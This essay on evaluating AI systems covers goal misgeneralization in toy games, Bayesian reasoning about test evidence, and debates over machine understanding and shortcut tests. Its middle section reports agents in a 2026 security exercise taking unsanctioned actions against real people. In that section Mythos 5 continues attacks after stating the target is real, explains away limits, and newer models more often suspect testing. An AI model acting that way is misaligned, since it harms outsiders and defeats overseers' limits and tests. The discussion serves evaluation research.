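The classic demonstrations date from 2022 and mostly used small neural networks playing simple games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, where the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

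An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often it would hit an invisible one. Their agent hit the visible coin more often than that, which suggests that the coin had some influence on it. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found almost no influence. Over 1,000 games, their agent earned nearly the same average reward whether or not it could see the coin.

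When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more random placement reduced the misses further. A little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the researchers let it appear in a larger and larger region around that corner, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

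In another of their games, keys and chests, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

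Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody had designed to fail. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining points for a correct visit and losing them for a wrong one. During training it sometimes had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck. This was a failure of ability, and the agent lost far fewer points than it did by competently following the wrong bot.

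### Agents that receive their goal in words

The user of a language model usually states the goal in the prompt, but other influences can still compete with it. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for each value before giving the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but for 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" Its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values, but the ten examples were equally consistent with always asking something first.

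*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds similar effects in agents. It tested them in grid worlds, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. In one setup, two routes to the goal were equally good and the key lay on one of them, so a preference for that route would show that the key influenced the agent. The paper conjectures that models learn in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

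An agent's goal can also change during a run. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, and they mostly kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too. A test that always starts from a clean record would miss this failure.

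An agent may end up with a mixture of goals. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) asked agents to state their goal at the end of a simulation. In runs where the only pressure to drift was a switch of goals, agents that had drifted almost always described a blend, such as a portfolio with both high profits and low emissions. Only GPT-4o mini ever gave the competing goal by itself.

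### How much one success tells

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a test result should change their mind. They start with the odds that the system is pursuing the intended goal rather than the proxy. For each result, they multiply those odds by the probability of that result under the intended goal, divided by its probability under the proxy.

Suppose a system has a 0.98 probability of succeeding on an ordinary test item whether it is pursuing the intended goal or a proxy. A hundred successes multiply the odds in favor of the intended goal by (0.98 / 0.98)¹⁰⁰, which is 1, so the evaluator learns nothing about which goal it is pursuing. Now suppose that on a new kind of case, the probability of success is 0.95 under the intended goal and 0.10 under the proxy. Three successes multiply the odds by (0.95 / 0.10)³, or about 857. An evaluator who started with even odds should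 now be 99.9% confident that the system is pursuing the intended goal rather than the proxy. An evaluator who started out thinking the proxy was a hundred times more likely should be about 90% confident.

A failure also changes the odds that the system is pursuing the intended goal rather than the proxy. It has probability 0.05 under the intended goal and 0.90 under the proxy, so it divides those odds by 18. After two successes and one failure, the odds are only about five times higher than at the start.

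The evaluator has to estimate the 0.10, and the invisible coin in CoinRun shows one way to do it. If the coin lies close to the direct route, an agent that ignores it might still hit it 60% of the time. Three successes would then multiply the odds by only about 4. The calculation also assumes that the three cases are independent, but three runs on one layout may provide little more evidence than one run. And it compares only the two goals that the evaluator thought of. If a third goal predicts success in the new cases equally well, those successes support it as much as the intended goal.

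### Building cases that separate the goals

An evaluator begins by listing goals that would have produced the same behaviour so far. One way to find them is to look for whatever never varied in training, such as the position of a coin, the colour of a label, or a partner that was always right. Outsiders who test a commercial model have usually seen little of its training, so they have to guess the candidate goals from what training commonly rewards, such as finishing the task or satisfying the grader.

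Someone also has to decide exactly what the intended goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the developer wanted the agent to seek lines.

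The next step is to build cases in which different goals would lead to different behavior, and to write down beforehand what behavior to expect under each goal. Suppose the ordered crate was both red and nearest to the loading bay in all the robot's layouts so far. The table gives three possible goals and what the robot would do under each.

| New case | Fetch the ordered crate | Fetch the red crate | Fetch the nearest crate |
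|---|---|---|---|
| Red label moved to a distant crate | Brings the ordered crate | Brings the distant crate | Brings the ordered crate |
| Ordered crate moved far away, label still on it | Brings the ordered crate | Brings the ordered crate | Brings the wrong crate |
| Ordered crate missing | Stops and reports | Brings any red crate it finds | Brings the wrong crate |

A robot that passes only the first case might still be fetching the nearest crate. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the end of a level could be heading right or heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues had to run a second test of this kind. They built levels with an end wall the agent could pass through. The agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it was heading right.

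The test includes a missing crate because, if the robot could complete every item, the test would not distinguish "fetch the crate" from "fetch the crate if you can do so properly". In some cases, the right response should be to stop or ask, for example when the order is ambiguous or the only route runs through a closed aisle. Each of these needs a similar case where the robot should go ahead, because otherwise a robot that always stops would pass. Gopher's question about the number 6 shows that a system can also ask too often.

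A failure in these cases may only mean that the new layout was too hard. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also testing agents on levels where the goals agree and measuring their performance on the proxy goal. An agent that does well at the proxy goal but badly at the intended one still has its skills. In the paper's version of keys and chests, an agent could reach at most three chests, so one carrying more than three keys was probably prioritizing keys too much.

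Test cases should also last as long as the intended use. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step games in which it collected apples for points and shields for protection against monsters. Monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so shields were useful. In 200-step games, the monsters were often all gone after a while, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

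### Not knowing the goal, not following it, and missing its limits

A robot can fail at the same task for three different reasons. If it can't read order numbers, it doesn't represent the goal at all, and it may need a better camera. If it reads the number correctly and still drives to the red crate, it represents the goal but pursues another, and it needs more varied training. If it gets the ordered crate by driving through a closed aisle, it has the right goal but misses the limits on how to pursue it, so the company might state those limits more clearly or put up a barrier.

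An evaluator can check whether the robot represents the goal by testing the necessary skill separately, for instance by having it match numbers to crates without driving anywhere. Shah and colleagues provisionally suggest counting a model as capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well. It isn't always clear whether a system represents the goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined the part of the system that estimates future reward. A visible coin had no discernible effect on that estimate, so it would be hard to justify saying that the system recognised the coin as the goal and preferred something else.

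The intended goal also includes limits on what the system may do. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. In the paper, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examines an incident of its own.

In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a security exercise. According to its *Incident Report*, the exercise ran on simulated networks, with real internet access deliberately switched on and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic's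 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

The agents were trying to solve the exercise, as AISI had asked. The institute had not told them to avoid involving outsiders, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear unsolvable by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. In August the institute could not say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. It therefore could not tell whether an agent had mistaken real people for part of the exercise or had known they were real and disregarded a limit.

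In an autumn follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) partly answered this question. They took the model's summary of its work just before a key step and added up to 16 statements indicating that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a closed simulation or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued in every run. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

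Mythos 5 could therefore state the limit when asked, but it often didn't act on it. The explicit instruction didn't work every time, but it worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred the limit. Of the seven models, five others also frequently went ahead when they said that doing so would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

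Mythos 5's arguments that the person was simulated were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, all of which supported continuing the task. They call this motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from the models' own answers and reasoning, which are hard to verify.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, and said the models appeared to have believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their statements alone.

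Its researchers reran parts of the incidents with changed evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, it went ahead much less often. Similar changes made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. Both models had attacked real targets, but Opus 4.7 seems to have lacked information about what it was authorised to attack, while Mythos 5 tended to explain such information away. Another model had stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

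Anthropic's pre-release tests now include an exercise with no permitted solution, where the right response is to stop. Evaluators should still ask why a model stopped. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to complete an attack on an outside party. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might well behave worse if the attack were easier.

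Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing them. This weakens the evidence, because a system with the wrong goal may do the right thing when it recognises a test. In the odds calculation, suppose a system with the proxy goal recognises half the cases as tests and succeeds in 95% of those. Its overall success rate rises from 0.10 to 0.525, and three successes multiply the odds by about 6 instead of 857.

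### Toy games and learned habits

The classic examples are toy games, and researchers arranged most of them to go wrong. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own examples therefore can't show much about how common the problem is. The sphere-following agent is an exception, and the incidents of 2026 involved some of the most capable models, though goal misgeneralization may not have caused those incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that finish their tasks, but their evidence is indirect, and Anthropic found no single root cause when it examined its own training. Nobody has a good estimate of how often goal misgeneralization occurs, so a developer can't assume that a particular system has it or that it doesn't.

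The word "goal" may also overstate what these systems learned. The CoinRun agent may just have had a habit of moving right. The keys and chests agent sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had. That looks more like an attraction to anything key-shaped than a plan.

Shah and colleagues avoid part of this objection by defining goals through behaviour. On their definition, a system has a goal in some setting if it behaves there in a way that performs the corresponding task well, even if it has no desire or inner representation. Langosco and colleagues offer a test for whether a system is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the system's path would be if it were seeking a destination with how probable the path would be if it were following fixed responses to what it sees. In a small grid world,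 the calculated probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that imitated a memorised route and broke down when the starting point moved. The researchers generated these paths by rule, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

An evaluator can test for the same difference with less work by blocking the robot's usual route. A robot that seeks the red crate will find another way round, while one that has a habit of turning left at the third shelf will get stuck. A developer needs to know which kind of robot it is to predict how it will behave when it meets a new barrier. The distinction doesn't matter to a customer who ordered a crate without a red label, because neither robot is looking for the crate that was ordered.

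## What it would mean for a system to understand its task

Suppose a system passes every check so far. It scored well without exploiting flaws in the test, and it pursued the intended goal when the evaluator used cases where the rival goals required different behavior. Many people would say that it understands its task. Others would disagree, often without disputing the results, because they mean something different by "understands."

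The differences are easier to see in an imaginary delivery game set in a simulated town with 400 addresses. In each round, the system has to drive a van to 20 randomly chosen addresses and drop off a parcel at each before the working day ends, without running out of fuel. It has won all 1,000 rounds it has played. Does it understand delivery?

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) use two imaginary programs to show how people can agree on a score and still disagree about understanding. Both programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements, and the other calculates it from Newton's formula, d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test, the table is right 83% of the time and the formula 76%. Someone who thinks understanding consists of good performance will say the first program understands falling objects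 better, while someone who treats performance only as evidence of how a program works inside will choose the second, because it contains the actual relation between time and distance.

### Understanding as a range of abilities

On one view, being able to do enough with something is all it takes to understand it. A courier understands delivery if she can explain why she takes the ring road on Fridays, predict when she will arrive, find another route when a bridge closes and notice that a customer has moved away. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a word's meaning can be identified with its use, so that a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word properly in different contexts. The philosopher James Woodward stresses the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

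The best argument for this view is that people already judge one another this way. For example, nobody has examined the courier's brain, and her employer sees no need to.

The usual objection is that a machine could imitate all this with an enormous table of stored answers. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, which would seem intelligent while only retrieving what someone had put there. Defenders of the ability view reply that an evaluator can try cases the table doesn't contain, such as a new falling time, for which Newton's formula still produces an answer.

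The delivery game already includes a test like this. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 20 addresses from 400, so no table could store a route for every possible round, and the system must be working out its routes. If the game had repeated the same ten rounds, ten stored routes would have been enough to win. But the thousand wins don't rule out a crude rule. If the deadline is generous, a system that always drives to the nearest remaining address might win every round without planning.

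On this view, the wins are therefore only slight evidence of understanding, because they establish one ability under one set of conditions. Someone who holds the view would next want to test the system by closing a bridge halfway through a round, asking when it expects to finish, and giving it a parcel for someone who no longer lives at the address. They would also have to decide how far to generalize from the results. As Chen and colleagues point out, a program that predicts falls in a vacuum might deserve credit for understanding falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum, and the observed answers don't settle which.

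### Understanding as a model of causes

Other researchers look for whatever produces the abilities. Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues (2016) say in *About Understanding* that an agent's understanding of a phenomenon depends on its models of that phenomenon, meaning the information it can use to explain, predict, recreate and make plans about it. Understanding comes in degrees, and is greater when the models cover more of the phenomenon's parts and represent those parts and their relations more accurately.

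Thórisson and colleagues also distinguish the relations within a phenomenon from its relations to other things. In the delivery game, the effect of a heavy load on fuel use is a relation within the phenomenon. Its relations to other things might include the customers' working hours, which explain why nobody answers the door at noon. A system could model either kind accurately without modeling the other at all.

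The argument for requiring a model is that a system needs one to handle new situations. Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, argue that a system can't systematically adapt what it knows unless it understands what made that knowledge true in the old situations. For example, a driver who knows that the ring road is faster because commuters fill the centre will drive through the centre on a public holiday, while a driver who has only learned that the ring road is faster will stay on it.

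Thórisson and colleagues propose four tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Prediction** is the weakest evidence, because correlations are often enough to predict what happens next.
- **Achieving goals** usually requires knowledge of causes, but a system can sometimes succeed through what they call "hacks" and "back doors".
- **Explanation** requires the system to pick out the causes that mattered.
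- **Recreation** means producing a model detailed enough to reproduce the phenomenon's essential features. Bieger and Thórisson give an example from electronics, where someone who understands logic gates should be able to build an OR gate from an AND gate and three NOT gates.

A thorough evaluation uses all four. Winning the delivery game is an example of achieving goals, which a system can do with hacks, so the win is again weak evidence of understanding. A supporter of this account would want the system to predict how a closed bridge would change its arrival time, identify what made a parcel late, and design a workable delivery round for a town it has never seen. Bieger and Thórisson accept explanations in a special-purpose language, or even a demonstration, so the system wouldn't have to use English.

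The main objection is that nobody has settled which internal features amount to understanding, or found a reliable way to detect them. Chen and colleagues add that having the right information inside a system isn't enough. If a brain scan showed that someone had encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but they kept misapplying it, most people would hesitate to say that person understood it.

One reply is to count a model only if it produces the system's behaviour. The two views then lead to many of the same experiments, but their supporters can still disagree about the results. Chen and colleagues mention a system that predicted taxi routes well even though the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. Someone who requires an accurate model would count those streets against the system even if every route it gave reached the right destination.

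Thórisson and colleagues built a system called AERA on their theory. It learned to take part in interviews, including the gestures and turn-taking, by observing people. They consider this strong evidence for the theory. The result shows that a system designed to build causal models can learn something complicated, but not that a system designed differently would need such models to do the same.

### Symbols and contact with the world

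The philosopher John Searle thought that no amount of correct behaviour could show that a computer understands anything. In the thought experiment he published in 1980, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes out answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

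1. If running the right program is enough to understand Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore running the program is not enough.

The same argument applies to the delivery game. Suppose the system receives only numbers, and the designers rename the van an ambulance and the parcels patients. The system would play exactly as before, which suggests that its numbers were never about parcels.

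The most common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. The man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and symbols might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics respond that there would now be two minds in one head, so the English-speaking mind's ignorance of Chinese proves little.

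Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing one. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in his first response, thought this showed only that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of connection to the world, and that another kind might work. Searle never fully answered this point, because his argument relies on what the man notices about himself, and a robot could be connected to the world without a man in between.

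Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reach a similar conclusion about language models with a different argument. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. Understanding an expression means recovering that intention. They argue that a system trained only on text can't learn the relation, because its training data contains only the expressions.

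"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which she accepts. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick.

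Searle assumed that a machine could behave perfectly without understanding. Bender and Koller expect the lack of understanding to show eventually in the machine's behavior, which makes their view easier to test. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears. That doesn't refute the argument, because Bender and Koller limited it to systems trained only to predict text, and developers now also train models on images, human ratings and the results of the models' own actions. But the argument barely applies to those models. Chen and colleagues report that some philosophers doubt the claim even for models trained only on text, because such a model is connected to strawberries and Napoleon through the people who wrote about them.

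For Searle, neither the thousand wins nor a million more in real towns would show that the machine understands, because that depends on whether it has whatever in a brain produces understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires contact with the world could accept that the system understands something, since Chen and colleagues note that the contact can be virtual when the thing to be understood is virtual. A system that has driven the simulated van might therefore understand that van without knowing what a real van is. The next step would be to tell it to leave a parcel with the neighbour who has the blue door, and see whether it can find a real blue door.

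### Kinds and degrees of understanding

A 2022 survey asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) cite this survey and suggest that the question may be too simple. Human understanding seems to rely on concepts, compact causal models that people can build from little data, while language models rely on an enormous number of statistical correlations. If these correlations let a machine do what people do with concepts, or do things people can't, it may be reasonable to call that a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Their examples include AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose chess style many players find alien.

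This view explains why tests designed for people can mislead when a machine takes them. A person who correctly answers questions about arguments has probably followed the arguments. Mitchell and Krakauer recount that a language model came close to human scores on a test of this kind largely by using words such as "not" as cues. They warn that with larger models, any such test may contain correlations too subtle for its designers to find.

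Critics can object that "understanding" loses its meaning if every success counts as some kind of understanding. Searle agreed that understanding has degrees, citing his own poor German, but said the computer's understanding "is zero". *Understanding Understanding* (2024) makes the milder complaint that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor say how to evaluate it. It proposes a framework based on the questions a system can answer and the explanations it can give.

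Supporters can reply that a claim about a kind of understanding can still be proved wrong if it is specific enough. Chen and colleagues ask anyone making such a claim to name the system, what it supposedly understands and the sense of "understand" they mean. For example, "The route planner understands delivery" is hard to test, but "The route planner, without human help, represents how load affects fuel use in this game" could easily turn out to be wrong.

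In 2022, Mitchell and Krakauer predicted that large statistical models would do best on problems that need vast amounts of recorded knowledge, and that people would do best where knowledge is limited and the causal mechanisms are strong. Their more general suggestion, that different minds suit different problems, doesn't depend on that prediction.

On this view, the thousand wins could show a lot about a narrow understanding of how to plan routes in this game, but almost nothing about the kind of understanding a human courier has. The next step would be to compare where the system and human couriers succeed and fail, and work out what mechanism explains the differences.

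### Performance and competence

Everyone in this dispute except Searle has to draw conclusions from behaviour at some point, and behaviour can make a system seem to understand more or less than it does. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb.

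Firestone's best example is babies, who have some grasp of gravity but lack control over their hands. When researchers show them puppet shows in which an object floats unsupported, they stare for longer, as if surprised. But they also drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, so an observer who saw only that might conclude that they don't know objects fall.

Removing an obstacle like this can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. This was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

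In the delivery game, a system that always drives to the nearest address would have a perfect record even if it could not plan. The evaluator could expose this by tightening the deadline until only a well-planned route succeeds. Another system might lose every round even though it knows exactly where to go, because the game requires a move every tenth of a second and the system takes half a second to choose one. In that case, the evaluator should slow the clock and run the test again. The change of harness that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 removed a similar obstacle.

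An evaluator can adjust a test this way only up to a point. Slowing the clock still leaves the system to do the planning, but highlighting the best next street would do the planning for it. It isn't always obvious whether a change leaves the task to the system or does part of it, especially with language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) apply the same distinction to these models.

Evaluators also need to check their assumptions about human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Before an evaluator concludes from a misdelivered parcel that a system doesn't understand addresses, they should find out how often human couriers misdeliver parcels.

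### Understanding the goal and understanding the domain

A system can have extensive knowledge of a domain without understanding the goal of its task. The delivery system might have a perfect model of the streets, the traffic and the fuel tank, yet represent success only as a parcel's coordinates matching an address. It would then leave a birthday cake in the rain outside an empty house. A courier on her first day doesn't know the town and will make late deliveries, but she knows that people order things because they want to have them, so she tries to leave the cake with a neighbour.

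More rounds of the game provide better evidence only of how well the system understands the domain. To test whether it understands the goal, an evaluator needs cases in which following the usual rule defeats the rule's purpose. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) want evaluators to check that a system understands what a "good outcome" means even in completely new situations. A system could fail this check because its understanding of the goal is too limited, even if it is following that goal as well as it can and has no rival goal of the kind described earlier.

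The system might also fail the cake task because it lacks knowledge of the domain. It could understand that the customer wants the cake intact and still leave it outside if it has no information about rain or doesn't know that water ruins cake. The evaluator can tell it these facts and repeat the test.

### Whether evaluators need the word

Some people think evaluators could drop the word "understanding" and ask only whether a system behaves reliably across its setting of use, meaning the real conditions, people and tasks it will encounter. If a company will use the delivery system only on rounds like those in the test, a thousand straight wins let it be 95% confident that the system loses fewer than about three rounds in a thousand. A finding about understanding would seem to add little. Bieger and colleagues, who care a great deal about understanding, accept that reliability in the specified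 range of situations is enough for specialised systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if machines came to use language as well as people in every context, no test could detect whether they "really" understood it in Searle's sense, and the answer would make no difference to anything we use language for.

People who want to keep the word "understanding" are thinking about situations nobody has tested. The figure of three in a thousand applies only to rounds chosen in the same way, and real towns have floods, strikes and street parties. Bieger and Thórisson argue that evaluators can't try every situation a general-purpose system might meet, so they need another reason to expect it to cope, and understanding would provide one. Chen and colleagues point out that a high score on the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, is taken as evidence of legal understanding because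 people who score well usually also have relevant experience and can handle new cases. GPT-4 also scored well, but its score doesn't give the same assurance.

I think the second group is right that past success alone tells us little about how a system will perform in new conditions. Understanding in Searle's sense can't fill that gap, because a system without it could behave identically. Understanding in Thórisson's sense can, and it supports specific expectations. A system with an accurate model of roads and fuel should cope with a closed bridge, but if its model leaves out customers, there is no reason to expect it to cope when a customer moves. An evaluator could write down these expectations without using the word "understanding".

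Even accurate understanding wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, since Mythos 5 could say that its target was a real person and still continue the attack. Evaluators may not be able to avoid the word "understanding", because other people will use it. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI psychiatrist with the power to prescribe drugs for anxiety. Whoever has to approve it will probably ask whether it understands anxiety. If the evaluator replies only with a success rate, the approver will have to guess what that implies for a patient unlike those in the test.

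## Tests that separate understanding from shortcuts

A system with an accurate model of the roads and one that has only memorised routes can score the same on ordinary rounds. An evaluator has to change something to tell them apart, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Researchers have changed the question, the situation, the way a system has to use its knowledge, and the system's internal state. Later work has complicated the original result in each case.

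### Changing the question

A system may have learned that a certain answer usually follows a certain kind of question. An evaluator can test whether it relies on this pattern by rewriting the question so that the usual answer is wrong. A system that uses the question's content should change its answer, while one that relies on the pattern should still give the usual answer. The evaluator can also delete the information needed to answer the question. A system that was using that information should then do no better than guessing.

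In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a 2021 study of a common-sense test. In one example from the test, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the owner must get "it" removed in one version and repaired in another. The model has to work out whether "it" is the tree or the roof. Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted parts of such sentences until they made no sense, and a language model called RoBERTa still picked the expected answer at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the score had therefore come from word associations, such as roofs being repaired more often than trees.

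The best-known recent dispute concerns Centaur, a language model that a team of cognitive scientists trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The training data contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a written record of the session so far. It did this better than models psychologists had built for the particular experiments. The team concluded that a single model might capture many aspects of human cognition.

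Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicted best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens and press one key to plant a tree and another to refuse it. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained. If Centaur had obeyed, it would have predicted the participants' choices poorly, because they had not pressed J every time. It did worse than with the original instructions but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the list of past choices, Centaur beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues.

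Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gave the instruction as "Please choose option A" and reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. Centaur's score depended on how much probability it gave to what each participant had actually done, so there were no correct answers in that sense.

That makes the misleading instruction a weaker test than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and its input showed a participant who was plainly not pressing J every time. A reader who fully understood the instruction might conclude that the participant was ignoring it, and predict accordingly. This kind of test works only if the old answer becomes clearly wrong, and here it was arguably still right.

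The result from the bare list of choices is harder to dismiss. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating or alternating, and a model can exploit these without any information about the experiment. Xie and Zhu (2025) had already argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the critics had shifted the burden of proof, but that they had tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with the full text.

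Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a much larger test on smaller models that they had trained on Centaur's data. They removed information in stages and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived. Let L be the model's average error, which is low when it gives high probability to what people actually chose. In an experiment with k options, guessing gives an error of ln k, so the share that survives is

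R = (ln k − L after removal) / (ln k − L with the full text).

With two options, guessing gives an error of 0.693. If removing the instructions raises the error from 0.50 to 0.53, R is 0.163 / 0.193, or about 0.84. That is also the average Oh and Gobet found for this step across 27 experiments and eight models.

| What the model received | Share of the advantage retained |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
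| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders for what participants saw and how they scored | −0.12 |
| Past choices and the list of allowed responses | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions barely hurt the models' performance, as Liu and Ding had found. But replacing "a small white triangle" with "a shape", and points won with "some points", made the models perform worse than guessing. Past choices alone were therefore not enough for the models to do well on average, although they may be enough on particular tasks, including two that Xie and Zhu examined.

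A deletion test is more informative when the model still does well, because that shows it did not need what the evaluator removed. If its score collapses, the model may have needed the missing text, or the odd text that remained may have disrupted its predictions. A score below chance hints at some disruption. Oh and Gobet kept the layout unchanged to limit this problem. They also shuffled the order of past trials in two experiments. The model's predictions barely changed when the trials were independent, but changed a good deal when each offer had depended on the participant's previous answer. A model relying on a single habit would be unlikely to respond correctly in both cases.

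None of this shows that the models learned something general about people. On experiments from the training collection, all 14 of Oh and Gobet's trained models beat the best model that had received no such training, but only three did so on 18 experiments from outside the collection.

### Changing the situation

An evaluator can also keep the goal the same but put the system somewhere unfamiliar. If the system still reaches the goal, it has learned something that applies beyond the routes it practised.

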